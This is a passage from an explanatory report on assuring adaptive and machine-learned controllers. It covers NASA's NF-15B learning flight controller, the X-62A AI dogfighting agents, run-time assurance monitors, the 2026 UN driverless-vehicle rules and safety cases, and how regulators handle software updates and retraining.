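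The proof depends on those two equations being complete. Suppose that a bent tail fin adds a steady push of size *d*, and take *a* = 0 for simplicity. The error then settles near *d*/*k* and never reaches zero, so the gain keeps rising:

*k* ≈ (3γ*d*²*t*)^(1/3)

Suppose also that the tail responds 0.1 seconds late. Such a loop becomes unstable when the gain exceeds π ÷ (2 × 0.1), or about 15.7 per second. If γ*d*² = 1, with time in seconds, the gain reaches that limit after about 1,290 seconds, or 21 minutes. The aircraft would fly well until then, so a ten-minute test flight would not reveal the instability. After that it would start to oscillate, and the oscillation would get worse because this gain can only rise.

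Theorists have since found proofs that hold despite disturbances, provided that engineers know how large the disturbances can be and use the right form of equations for the aircraft. The redesign by Dydek and colleagues, for example, treats a fault as a loss of control effectiveness and assumes known limits on how far the tail surfaces can move. The proof may not cover other kinds of fault. Even a valid proof may guarantee only that the error stays below some bound, and the aircraft could break up before the error reaches it.

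### NASA's F-15 learns in stages

NASA later tested neural networks on a heavily modified F-15 fighter in its Intelligent Flight Control System project. The first network learned from wind-tunnel data how the aircraft responded to its controls, and did not change during flight (NASA, 2021). Tech Briefs reports that these flights ended in April 1999. NASA later tested a network that learned in flight, assessing whether it could identify the aircraft's characteristics and retain them.

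In 2006 NASA let a network change how the aircraft handled, in real time and with failures deliberately introduced, as *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* records. This network added a correction to the commands of a conventional controller. It adjusted each of its weights 80 times a second:

change in *W* = −*G*(*UB* + *L*|*U*|*W*) × 0.0125 seconds

*U* is the error, *B* is an input such as the pitch rate, and *G* sets the speed of learning. The first term moves the weight in the direction that should reduce the error, and the second, whose strength is *L*, pulls it back towards zero. NASA also capped the weights and gave the network a dead zone, within which it ignored errors less than 20% larger than those seen in fairly aggressive flying with nothing wrong. These measures guard against the kind of slow growth that ruins the controller in the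 21-minute example.

#### A jammed tail surface

In the first set of tests, NASA froze one of the two tail surfaces and asked two pilots to fly in formation with another aircraft. They rated the handling from 1 (best) to 10. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, give these ratings for precise tracking:

| Tail surface frozen | Pilot | Learning off | Learning on |
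|---|---|---|---|
| At its normal position | A | 5, then 3 on a later date | 3 |
| At its normal position | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees away | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2 degrees away | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees away | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4 degrees away | B | 3 | 4 in both |

Pilot A's rating improved from 5 to 3 without the network's assistance, apparently because the pilot had learned to fly the damaged aircraft. With learning on, both pilots generally found the pitch response better, but pilot B twice got into a rolling oscillation (pilot and aircraft kept overcorrecting), which never happened to pilot A.

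Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced most of the trouble to one weight, which fed rolling motion into the pitch control. Another weight could have compensated, but the network did not adjust it because the errors in roll stayed inside the dead zone. NASA could have made the dead zone smaller, but the network might then have reacted to everything.

The two pilots had the same software and the same simulated failures. Their flying gave the network different errors to learn from, so it became a different controller for each pilot. Testers of such a system therefore have to cover the histories that might lead to a situation as well as the situation itself. If a pilot makes one of four kinds of manoeuvre each minute, there are about a million possible sequences after ten minutes (4¹⁰).

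#### A less stable aircraft

The learning network did better in the second set of tests. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes how NASA reprogrammed the canards, small surfaces ahead of the wing, to make the aircraft less stable. At one setting, the conventional controller's feedback could have lost about 18% of its strength before the aircraft became unstable, compared with about 44% with learning on.

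But the weights kept changing when the pilot repeated a test that involved moving the stick back and forth faster and faster, and one hit its cap. The aircraft then followed its ideal response more closely, but its margin against fast oscillations shrank. The network had no measurement of that margin, so it could not adjust for it. To calculate the margins, Bosworth had to freeze the weights at their average values, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary.

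#### Limits on the network's authority

The network ran on a single computer with no duplicate, so NASA had to assume that it might suddenly command a control surface to the limit of its travel. The flight-control computers monitored altitude, speed, acceleration and other quantities, and returned the aircraft to the conventional controller if any of them left a preset range. In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, Larson, Burken and colleagues report that when engineers simulated a sudden pitch-up command, the computers switched the network off at 6 g, but the aircraft was already rotating and reached about 10.5 g. In a similar test in roll, the acceleration never reached its limit, so the computers left the network on.

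NASA's solution was to monitor the network's commands instead of their effects. A "floating limiter" placed a moving window around each command. The command could vary freely inside the window, but the window moved slowly, so a command that kept pushing in one direction soon reached the edge. The limiter then stopped the learning, and if the push lasted another tenth of a second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll, it switched the network off. In the same pitch-up test, this held the acceleration to about 2.3 g.

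Engineers checked the limiter by simulating a sudden command at every half-second of each manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. They did not fly a test if any run put more than 80% of the design load on the airframe, unless further simulation with a real pilot's inputs brought the load down. Sometimes the limiter was too strict and switched the network off almost as soon as it came on.

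### AI agents in the X-62A

The X-62A programme involved much larger changes between flights. The X-62A is an F-16 that the US Air Force modified so that its computers can imitate other aircraft. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used it to test machine-learned agents that fly fighters in dogfights. An early agent beat a human pilot in all five rounds of a simulated contest, but The Washington Times (2024) reports that its developers had not yet trained it to follow the rules that keep pilots safe.

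Real flights began in December 2022, less than three years after the programme's first simulated dogfights, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Safety pilots in the cockpit could switch the agent off, and the aircraft's own computers limited what the agent could do. The team had made 21 test flights by September 2023, when the X-62A first flew against a crewed F-16. The X-62A practised defensive manoeuvres before offensive ones, and only then flew nose to nose. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph. If that was their closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds apart, too little time for a safety pilot to notice a mistake and correct it. The Air Force said the safety pilots never had to switch the agent off during the dogfights.

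Over those 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. This allowed fast progress, but each version flew very little. Even if one unchanged version had made all 21 flights without a dangerous failure, that would show with 95% confidence only that such failures happen on fewer than about one flight in seven. The X-62A's safety therefore depended mainly on the pilots and the limits placed on the agent. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the Air Force Test Pilot School, saw no way at the time to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

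The tests have since moved to more ordinary aircraft. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit. The kit does not change the jet's core software, and a pilot on board can take back control with a switch. DARPA plans to test several agents in the air together.

### Run-time assurance

The F-15's limiter is an example of run-time assurance, which does not require engineers to predict everything a complex controller might do. They build such a system roughly as follows:

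1. They choose a hazard, such as hitting the ground, and the measurements that reveal it.
2. They write a backup controller that is simple enough to verify by conventional methods, and work out from which situations it can still recover.
3. In flight, the monitor repeatedly calculates what would happen if the backup took over.
4. It switches to the backup while a recovery is still possible, with some margin to spare.
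5. It gives control back only under conditions that the engineers have set in advance.

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed this arrangement in the 1990s as the Simplex architecture. They originally wanted to let engineers upgrade control software while a system was running, since the trusted backup would take over if an upgrade was faulty. In 2017 ASTM International, a standards organisation, published F3269, a standard practice for using the architecture in drones, and in 2021 extended the standard to aircraft in general. Under F3269, the monitor, the switch and the backup have to meet the assurance level required for the hazard, so the complex function can meet a lower one.

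#### How early must the monitor act?

Suppose an aircraft is descending at 100 metres per second. The monitor and backup need 1.5 seconds to react and roll the wings level, and the backup can then slow the descent by 20 m/s every second. The engineers add 80 metres for sensor errors and clearance. The monitor must act at a height of:

100 × 1.5 + 100² ÷ (2 × 20) + 80 = 150 + 250 + 80 = 480 metres

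If it waited until 300 metres, the aircraft would lose 150 metres before the pull-up began and would hit the ground at about 63 metres per second. At twice the rate of descent, the necessary height rises to 1,380 metres, because the pull-up distance grows with the square of the speed. A single fixed height would therefore be either too low for a steep dive or too high to allow ordinary low flying. The F-15's first monitor had the same weakness, because it acted only when the acceleration reached a limit and didn't account for what would happen next.

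The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, in service since 2014, performs this calculation continuously. It compares a predicted escape path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g. It waits until almost the last moment, because pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. In 2016 it rescued a student pilot over Arizona who had passed out in a hard turn, and the Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. This record is probably the best evidence that run-time assurance works, although terrain is an unusually easy hazard to handle because it does not move.

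#### What the monitor cannot cover

A monitor protects only against hazards that it can measure. The F-16's system does not account for a tower that is missing from its map, and it does not check for other aircraft. A monitor that relied on the same false angle-of-attack reading as MCAS would not have flagged the nose-down commands as an error.

Small gaps of this kind can account for most of the risk. Suppose a complex controller does something dangerous once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and backup miss one such case in a million. The combined rate is 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per hour, which meets the limit for a catastrophic failure. But if 1% of the dangerous actions involve something the monitor does not measure, the rate is at least 10⁻³ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ per hour, ten thousand times higher, however reliably the monitor catches the rest.

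The backup must also be able to reach a safe state from the situation in which it takes over. The X-15 had no useful tail control in the thin air at the top of its climb, so a backup that relied on the tail could not have straightened it there. A monitor that later detected the violent oscillation and switched to a fixed gain might have stopped the oscillation, but by then the aircraft was upside down in a dive at more than four times the speed of sound, and nobody knows whether a fixed-gain controller could have pulled it out. Driverless cars can have the same problem even at walking pace, as the Cruise car in San Francisco did when it pulled over with a woman underneath it.

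An adaptive controller is most useful after damage, when the conventional controller performs worst, but the conventional controller is usually the backup. On the F-15, NASA first flew each destabilised setting with learning off, so the pilots knew they could manage if the network switched off. A crew in a real emergency would not have that assurance.

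## The 2026 United Nations rules for automated driving

NASA and the US Air Force flew their learning controllers with pilots on board who could take over. A company that sells driverless cars to the public cannot count on having someone on board who can do the same, and it has to satisfy the regulators of every country where it sells. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, adopted the first worldwide rules for driverless cars. They apply to any system that does all the driving within a stated operational design domain, including level 3 systems, which may ask a person to take over.

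The forum adopted two versions of the rules with the same technical requirements, because countries regulate cars in two ways. UN Regulation No. 185 is for type approval, used in the European Union, Japan and South Korea, in which an authority examines a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 can also serve countries that use self-certification, such as the United States and Canada, where the manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet the rules and the regulator may check after sale.

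Neither version sets a maximum crash rate. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on the company's safety management, safety case and in-service reports than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules.

### Legal status

Neither version binds a carmaker yet. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation 185 on 30 July. It will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the underlying 1958 treaty object within six months, by the end of January 2027. It would take effect that day, except in countries that had objected or had chosen not to apply it yet. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, from UN News, put the wait at roughly one month, which cannot be right for Regulation 185.

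The Global Technical Regulation comes under a separate treaty from 1998. The European Union and eleven countries, including China, Russia and the United States, voted for it, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The vote put it on a UN register, but it has no legal force in a country until that country writes it into its own rules. A country may adopt all or part of the text, and a country that decides it cannot do so must tell the forum why, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) predicts that the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations.

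China has moved faster, publishing a mandatory standard for level 3 and level 4 vehicles on 30 July. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the standard will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. In January, China's representative told the UN drafters that the national rules would build on their draft and add more detail.

In November 2026, the forum also considered a guidance document that explains how to interpret the requirements and what evidence might satisfy them. GlobalAutoRegs describes an earlier draft as adding no new obligations. The forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Regulation 185 could therefore take effect before governments have agreed on how to interpret it.

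### What a manufacturer must show

A manufacturer first needs a safety management system, a set of audited processes for finding and controlling risks from development until the last car is out of service. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) notes that these duties also apply to suppliers and software developers. An auditor could have found that Uber had no safety plan without examining any software.

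The manufacturer must then test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and must show that the tests themselves are credible. Credibility matters most for simulation. Suppose a simulated car stops from 50 km/h in 12 metres, but the real car needs 14. In a scenario where the simulated car stops one metre short of a pedestrian, the real one would hit the pedestrian at about 13 km/h. Running thousands of such scenarios would not reveal the error, because they would all share it. Engineers can find it by repeating some of the scenarios on a track and comparing the results. The authority can judge whether the test methods are suitable, and may ask for demonstrations or further tests.

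The requirements for driving itself are broad. Sidley quotes the draft as requiring that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". If the system cannot avoid a collision, it must try to reduce the severity. It must also obey traffic law and reach a safe state when it cannot continue.

#### A small safety case

The safety case connects all this evidence to the conclusion that the car poses no unreasonable risk. It has three kinds of parts. A claim is a statement about safety, evidence is a test result or record, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Waymo's trouble with school buses can illustrate the structure. Suppose a robotaxi company claims that its cars pose no unreasonable risk to children getting on or off a school bus, and supports this with four narrower claims (the details are invented):

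| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises a stopped school bus | The test images cover every bus model and kind of weather in the service area | Recognition results on images kept out of training |
| It stays stopped until the red lights go off | The simulator agrees with track tests, so its results should hold on the road | 3,000 simulated encounters without a violation |
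| New software will not undo this | Engineers repeat the tests before each release | Test records for the last ten releases |
| Staff will notice a violation | The cars record every encounter with a school bus | An audit of one month's recordings |

An assessor can now question each step. Under the zero-failure formula, 3,000 encounters without a violation support only the claim that the violation rate is below about one in 1,000, even if the encounters are varied enough to count as independent. A fleet that meets 500 stopped school buses a day could still drive past one every two days. The company would have to gather more evidence or make a weaker claim and defend it.

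Waymo's experience is the most direct test of the third claim, because its problem came with a software release. Repeating the old tests would have caught the problem only if they ran long enough to include what the cars did after stopping. A table like this one makes it easier to ask whether the tests run that long, but someone still has to think of the question.

#### The competent and careful driver

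The car must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". This is a higher standard than the average driver, but the rules do not specify a crash rate or reaction time for it.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed explanation of the careful-driver standard. Under the proposal, the driver is a general point of comparison, and manufacturers should explain how they apply it, taking account of national differences. They may compare the car with a model of a human driver, check its behaviour against what a careful driver would do, or combine methods. The proposal does not favour any method.

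The choice of method can change the result, as with the Waymo that hit a child near a Santa Monica school. Under the first method, the car did better than the human in Waymo's comparison. Under the second, an assessor might object that a careful driver would have been going more slowly. A manufacturer that can choose the method has an incentive to pick the one its car passes, so the authority needs to ask for both.

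#### Reports from service

After approval, the manufacturer must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Sandhu and colleagues list collisions, driving outside the operational design domain, emergency manoeuvres and cybersecurity incidents among the critical events. Each car must record safety data that investigators can retrieve. The manufacturer must also be able to disable the driving system remotely and keep it off until it is authorised again, which gives a regulator a practical way to withdraw permission from a whole fleet.

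A manufacturer that must report a problem may not have to fix it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission and its research centre proposed guidance in May 2026 under which a manufacturer would analyse every occurrence but could close the case without making every correction it had identified. This is partly sensible, since a hasty software change can introduce a worse fault, but it also lets a company decide that a known problem is not worth fixing, unless the authority objects.

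The drafters already have corrections to make. In October the UK pointed out that the definition of a "critical occurrence" was logically inconsistent and that some requirements had no matching instructions for assessing them. The European Commission proposed measurable criteria for reportable events and an emergency plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The emergency plan addresses a real weakness, since seven Waymo cars entered the same kind of construction zone on one day.

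The Commission also wants manufacturers to track warning signs that come before crashes. It tested some on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, which means it would rank a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This measure is useful for spotting trends across a fleet but much less useful for judging a single event, because normal driving is so common that most short gaps do not end in a crash.

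### May the car learn on the road?

The rules also address learning inside the vehicle. Sandhu and colleagues call this provision a "prohibition on self-modifying AI" in their heading, but in the next sentence they describe it as an assumption that the software will not learn in the vehicle in a way that changes its driving in real time.

A prohibition would require an authority to refuse a car that learns on the road. An assumption only marks the limits of what the drafters had in mind, so a manufacturer might still argue that its learning car met the other requirements. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025) lists a paper that two industry associations submitted in December 2025 to clarify the draft's "statement on use of artificial intelligence". That title fits an assumption slightly better than a prohibition, but it is weak evidence.

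The practical difference may be small. A safety case describes the software that the manufacturer tested, so it would soon be out of date if the car changed its own driving. According to another paper on the UN work, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, it is settled practice that regulated safety systems do not train incrementally in the field, and that retraining produces a new version, which the manufacturer must validate again and release under the UN's software-update rules.

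Even a model that never changes can be hard to justify in a safety case. In October Japan asked the drafters to consider end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding how to drive. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan was concerned that investigators might be unable to see why such a system made a decision or to reproduce it. With an end-to-end system, the company in the school-bus example could not test recognition separately from the decision to stay stopped, so it would need far more evidence about how the complete car behaves. Japan proposed identifying the problems first and deciding on any new requirements later.

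### Critics of safety cases

Nancy Leveson, whose experiments on independently written programs appeared in the first section, made a well-known objection to safety cases in 2011. She said that engineers who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. She wanted them to look for ways the system could be unsafe instead. She also complained that there was little evidence that safety cases make systems safer.

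A British accident strengthened her argument. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry, the Nimrod Review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. BAE Systems, which prepared the safety case, had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, while giving its customer the impression that the work was complete. Those involved had largely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

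Defenders of safety cases can answer that this one was bad, and that Haddon-Cave did not recommend abolishing them. He wanted them shorter, easier to read and renamed "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two researchers on software assurance, answer the charge of bias more directly. Their method requires developers to search for "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false, and to record how they dealt with each one. For the school-bus claim, a defeater might be that the simulator's buses never wait longer than 20 seconds.

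This is a good answer to Leveson if developers really search for defeaters, but a company with a launch date may record only those it can already answer. The usual protection is an independent assessor. The Nimrod's safety case had one, QinetiQ, and the review criticised it for failing to do the job properly. The UN rules allow authorities to audit, demand demonstrations and order more tests. Whether the rules prevent a failure like the Nimrod's depends mostly on whether authorities have the staff and expertise to use those powers.

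Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, supported much of the draft, including the safety case and the reporting duties, but objected that a comparison with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective criteria. It also warned that, without independent evaluation, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". Industry groups welcomed the draft's flexibility, because a fixed test designed for today's robotaxis might not suit lorries or newer designs.

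Both sides have a point, but Consumer Reports was writing about the United States, where nobody has to review a safety case before the car goes on sale. The same safety case is much stronger evidence in a country with type approval, where an authority must review it first.

### Approval before sale or a check afterwards

Type approval lets Europe limit how many automated cars are on the road while evidence is scarce. Since 2022, a special EU scheme has let manufacturers register up to 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type per year. In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to lift that limit, starting with cars that park themselves. These cars may drive no faster than 30 km/h. Their tests include stopping for a small obstacle behind a bend or at the foot of a ramp, and the approval authority sets the pass marks.

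The limit gives the authority a chance to discover a fault while there are still few victims, though it does not make the car any safer. Suppose the design has an unnoticed fault that makes it ten times as deadly as human drivers. If 1,500 cars each drive 100 miles a day, they cover about 55 million miles in a year. At the US death rate used earlier, they would cause about six deaths in that time. A fleet of 100,000 would cause about 400.

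Countries that apply Regulation 185 will recognise each other's type approvals, so manufacturers can sell a car approved in one country in the others without repeating the process. But a careless authority could then let a dangerous car into every participating market. An authority also can't judge what it doesn't see, as the FAA's approval of the 737 MAX showed.

In the United States, by contrast, automated driving does not need federal approval before a car goes on sale. Tesla itself certifies that its Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi designed without a steering wheel or pedals, meets the federal safety standards. NHTSA can investigate, as it has done with the Cybercab. The standards cover matters such as brakes, lights and crash protection, but not how well an automated system drives, so meeting them does not show that the car drives well.

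An earlier case shows how slow a check after certification can be. In 2022 Amazon's subsidiary Zoox certified its own robotaxi, which also lacks a steering wheel and pedals. NHTSA questioned whether the vehicle met standards written for cars with drivers, a dispute about paperwork and equipment rather than the car's ability to drive. The agency closed the matter only in August 2025, when it gave Zoox an exemption for demonstration rides and Zoox agreed to remove its statements that the vehicle complied.

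The United States cannot simply add the UN's safety case to this system. As Sidley points out, federal law requires vehicle standards to be objective, because a manufacturer has to know whether it complies and NHTSA has to be able to prove a violation. "Competent and careful" is too vague for either purpose. European authorities can use such a phrase because they discuss its meaning with the manufacturer before they approve the car.

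A driving-competence test would suit the American system better, since any two testers could run it and get the same result. NHTSA has begun work on testing how driverless cars behave. In a December 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 59% of US adults strongly supported a "vision test" to show that automated cars detect and respond to people and objects as well as a human driver would, and another 20% somewhat supported it. Uber's car could have failed such a test, but Cruise's would probably have passed, because nobody had thought of a person being trapped under the car.

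Most US federal work on driving behaviour is voluntary for now. On 31 July 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on new guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, safety management, work zones, emergency crews and the driving skills a system needs. The comment period runs until July 2027 and may be extended. In September 2025 NHTSA announced that it would revise equipment standards that assume a human driver, such as those for gear displays and windscreen wipers. In Congress, Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act in February 2026. The bill would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace today's state-by-state rules with a clearer federal framework. Consumer Reports wants any federal rules to leave states and cities free to regulate these cars. States and cities have so far acted fastest, as California did with Cruise.

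## Updates, retraining and memory: keeping approval valid when a system changes

When a carmaker retrains its driving software, the UN rules treat the result as a new version that needs fresh validation. Some companies release new versions every few weeks, so they cannot repeat years of testing each time. They have to work out from what changed how much of the old evidence still applies.

### Four ways a system can change

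Engineers reviewing a software update can compare the new code line by line with the old. Evidence about the unchanged parts may still be valid, but the parts interact, as Waymo found when an update led some of its cars to drive past stopped school buses.

Retraining by the maker is harder to review because it can change every number in a neural network at once. Suppose the old network classifies 9,500 of 10,000 test images correctly and the new one 9,600. The new network may have corrected 300 mistakes and introduced 200. If most of the new mistakes involve pedestrians at night, the car has become more dangerous even though the network's score went up.

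A system that learns in service may never have a finished version to test. Its copies can also grow different from one another, as happened with NASA's F-15 controller when two pilots flew it in different ways. Evidence from one copy is then of little use in judging another.

Finally, developers or users can change the rest of a system without changing the model. An AI agent, which pursues a task over many steps by using tools, usually combines a model with written instructions, a set of tools and a store of notes from earlier work. If an agent was tested with read-only access to a database and someone later lets it delete records, a mistake that was harmless in the tests can now destroy data.

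Evidence that a system is safe can become outdated even if the system hasn't changed, because its surroundings change. For example, a hospital might buy new scanners whose images differ from the training data. *AEGIS*, a paper on governing medical AI, points out that the US database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual loss of accuracy, since that is not a reportable event. Aviation has a similar gap. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) finds that guidance for the period after release remains vague or leaves the work to developers and operators.

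### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

A fleet of driverless cars that covers 12 million miles a month would need 23 months to reach the 275 million miles required to compare its death rate with that of human drivers. If it received new software every month, it would use 23 versions in that time, and none would drive more than 12 million miles. Under the zero-failure formula, a month without a death shows only that the current version causes fewer than 25 deaths per 100 million miles, which is about 23 times the human rate.

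The company therefore has to argue that the older miles still count. As with a newly approved system, a small doubt can account for much of the risk. Suppose the previous version caused one death per 100 million miles, and there is a 1% chance that the update made the cars 100 times as deadly. The expected rate is then:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99 deaths per 100 million miles

This doubt has almost doubled the estimated risk. A month without a death, over 12 million miles, would practically rule out such a fault, which would have only a six-in-a-million chance of causing no deaths in that distance. A fault that made the cars ten times as deadly would have a 30% chance of causing none.

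Engineers start with an impact analysis, tracing which safety claims depend on the changed part. A new display font should not affect braking, but a retrained camera network affects every claim that relies on what it recognises. In an end-to-end system, engineers may have to reopen nearly every safety claim.

Regression tests then check whether the new version still does what the old one did. Engineers need to compare individual cases as well as average scores, because the average in the earlier example would show only the net gain from 300 corrections and 200 new mistakes. They also need some fresh tests, because a team that sees the same ones every month will gradually tune the software to pass them.

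Releasing an update to part of the fleet first reduces the harm from faults that the tests missed. If 5% of the fleet uses the new version for a week, those vehicles drive about 140,000 miles. A fault that causes a dangerous event every 100,000 miles on average then has a 75% chance of appearing. It would cause an average of 1.4 dangerous events that week, compared with 28 if the whole fleet had switched. But a fault that appears once in 10 million miles has only a 1.4% chance of appearing in that week. Cruise estimated that the behaviour behind its San Francisco crash was at least that rare.

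Rollback, or returning to the previous version, limits the damage once someone notices a fault. The company must have kept a working copy of that version and decided beforehand what would trigger a rollback. The old version must also still suit current conditions, which it may not if the new one fixed an urgent problem or changed the map format.

### Three legal routes for an update

Regulators have found different ways to avoid repeating a full approval for every change.

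| | UN Regulation 156 | US change control plan | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Vehicles that allow software updates | Medical devices that use AI | High-risk AI systems |
| Settled in advance | The company's process for handling updates | A list of changes and the tests each must pass | Changes planned and documented at the first assessment |
| If an update falls outside it | The type approval may need extending | The maker probably needs new authorisation | The provider needs a new assessment if the change is "substantial" |
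| Status | In force since January 2021 | In use | Main requirements apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |

#### Vehicle software

*UN Regulation No 156* (UNECE, 2021) requires a carmaker to have a software update management system. An authority checks the system and issues a certificate with an expiry date. For each update, the carmaker must record the update's purpose, which vehicle functions it may affect and whether any of those functions are type-approved. The record must also confirm that the update passed verification and validation.

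The carmaker has to assess whether the update affects the vehicle's type approval, including whether the existing test results still cover the changed vehicle. They clearly do if the update only corrects a spelling mistake in a menu of the brake software. If the update retrains a driving network, a strict reader could say that the old results never cover it, and every monthly retraining would then need the authority's attention. A more lenient reader could accept the regression tests as enough evidence that the old results still apply. Because the carmaker makes this judgement first, the authority may not look closely at an update that the carmaker has wrongly called minor.

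An identification number links the software to each approval it affects. UL's *Software update management systems according to UNECE R156*, a guide from a testing company, gives the example of steering, which falls under UN Regulation 79, so the number begins with "RX79". According to the guide, a carmaker must also be able to restore the previous state if an update fails or is interrupted. This protects a driver whose car loses its connection during an update, but not one whose new software installs correctly and then drives badly.

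Governments are still working out how approvals should apply to cars already on the road. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a proposal from May 2026 would let manufacturers seek separate approvals for the software in new cars and in registered ones. Germany has reported a case in which one authority certified a company's update process and another approved its vehicle, which made assessment and enforcement difficult. Germany wants the same authority to do both. The UK replied that the certificate covers a manufacturer's entire organisation, so the change would have huge consequences for companies that deal with several authorities.

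#### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve future changes along with the device itself. Congress wrote this power into law in December 2022. The method is a predetermined change control plan, which FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides into three parts:

- A description of each planned change, including whether software or a person will put it into effect.
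- A protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with pass marks set in advance.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

A maker can release a later change without asking the FDA again if the change is in its predetermined change control plan and the maker follows the plan's protocol. The FDA recommends that the plan include only a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. It reissued its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025 and kept the same basic approach.

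One of the agency's hypothetical examples is software that warns intensive-care staff when a patient is becoming unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the software still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original. If the retrained model can also predict an emergency before it begins, the maker cannot advertise this ability without a new application, because the plan contains no test for it. In another example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it as planned but has to use a different standard for the correct answers, which probably requires a new application too.

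The protocol must compare each new version with the original device as well as with the last version. Suppose the original detects 95% of emergencies and the plan allows a loss of two percentage points. If the maker compared each version only with the one before, five updates could reduce detection to 85% without failing a test. If the maker also compared each version with the original, any version that detected less than 93% would fail.

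A version that fails must stay out of use, and the maker must record the failure. The maker may repeat a test after tracing the failure to something unrelated to the plan. This is reasonable when a file was corrupted, but repeated attempts also make it more likely that a model passes by luck. If a model that is no better has a 5% chance of passing, and the maker tries 20 such models on independent test data, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. An inspector could discover the repeated attempts from the failure records.

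The developers of Fibresolve, an AI system that helps to diagnose a lung disease, updated it under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the original's targets for detecting the disease and for ruling it out. No patient's data could appear in both training and testing. The developers also compared the two versions' results for subgroups of patients, since a better average can hide a worse result for one group.

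The plan may include automatic updates, and the FDA suggests that makers limit how far these can go. But Healthcare Dive reported that, as of November 2024, the agency had not authorised any device that adapts by itself. According to *AEGIS*, US regulators had authorised more than 1,500 medical devices with machine learning by June 2026, and makers generally lock such devices after approval. So there is a legal route for devices that learn in service, but most experience so far is with retraining by the maker.

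#### The EU AI Act

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after release, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

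This resembles the American plan but is much less detailed. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how precisely a provider must define the permitted changes. A provider might write "accuracy will stay above 90%", which would allow the system to become much worse for a small group of users. There is also often less outside review. For most stand-alone high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, the provider does the conformity assessment itself, whereas the FDA reviews every change control plan before authorising it.

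The main requirements do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments that came into force in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, including medical devices. The article on new assessments was not postponed, but it has little practical effect until the requirements apply. Cars and aircraft mostly follow their own sectors' rules, and under the amendments so does machinery.

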